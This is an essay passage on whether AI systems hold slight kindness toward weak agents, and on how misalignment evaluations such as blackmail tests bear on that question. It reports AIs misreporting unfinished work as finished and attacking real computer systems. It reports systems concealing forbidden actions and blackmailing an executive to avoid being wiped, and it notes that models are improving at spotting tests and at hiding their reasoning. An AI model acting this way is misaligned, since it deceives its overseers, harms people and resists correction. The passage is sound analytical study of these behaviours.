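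Behavior outside tests is harder to fake, and it is mixed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose persuasive write-ups convince reviewers that unfinished work is finished, sometimes even when the reviewer was told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Lindsey mentions more serious cases, in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. These systems evidently don't have all the values their developers wanted, but they might still have a little kindness.

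The blackmail tests have the same limitation, because an AI that refuses to blackmail Kyle gives up its only chance to avoid being wiped. An AI that would devote a millionth of its resources to helping the weak might still blackmail him, just as people who care a little about chickens still eat them. So a high rate of blackmail isn't strong evidence against slight kindness.

A low rate of blackmail isn't strong evidence of kindness either. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, the trained model's stated objections were that blackmail would violate Kyle's privacy, manipulate him with threats, put the model's survival ahead of its integrity, and set a bad precedent for other AI systems. An AI could follow rules against all of these without caring what Kyle wanted. Kyle also isn't a weak agent in the relevant sense, because his company has the power to switch the AI off.

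To test for kindness in the narrow sense, you would give an AI an easy way to help someone who could never reward or punish it, in a situation where its training had never rewarded that kind of help. You would also have to make sure the AI didn't suspect a test, which gets harder as models improve at recognizing tests and at reasoning without writing their thoughts down.
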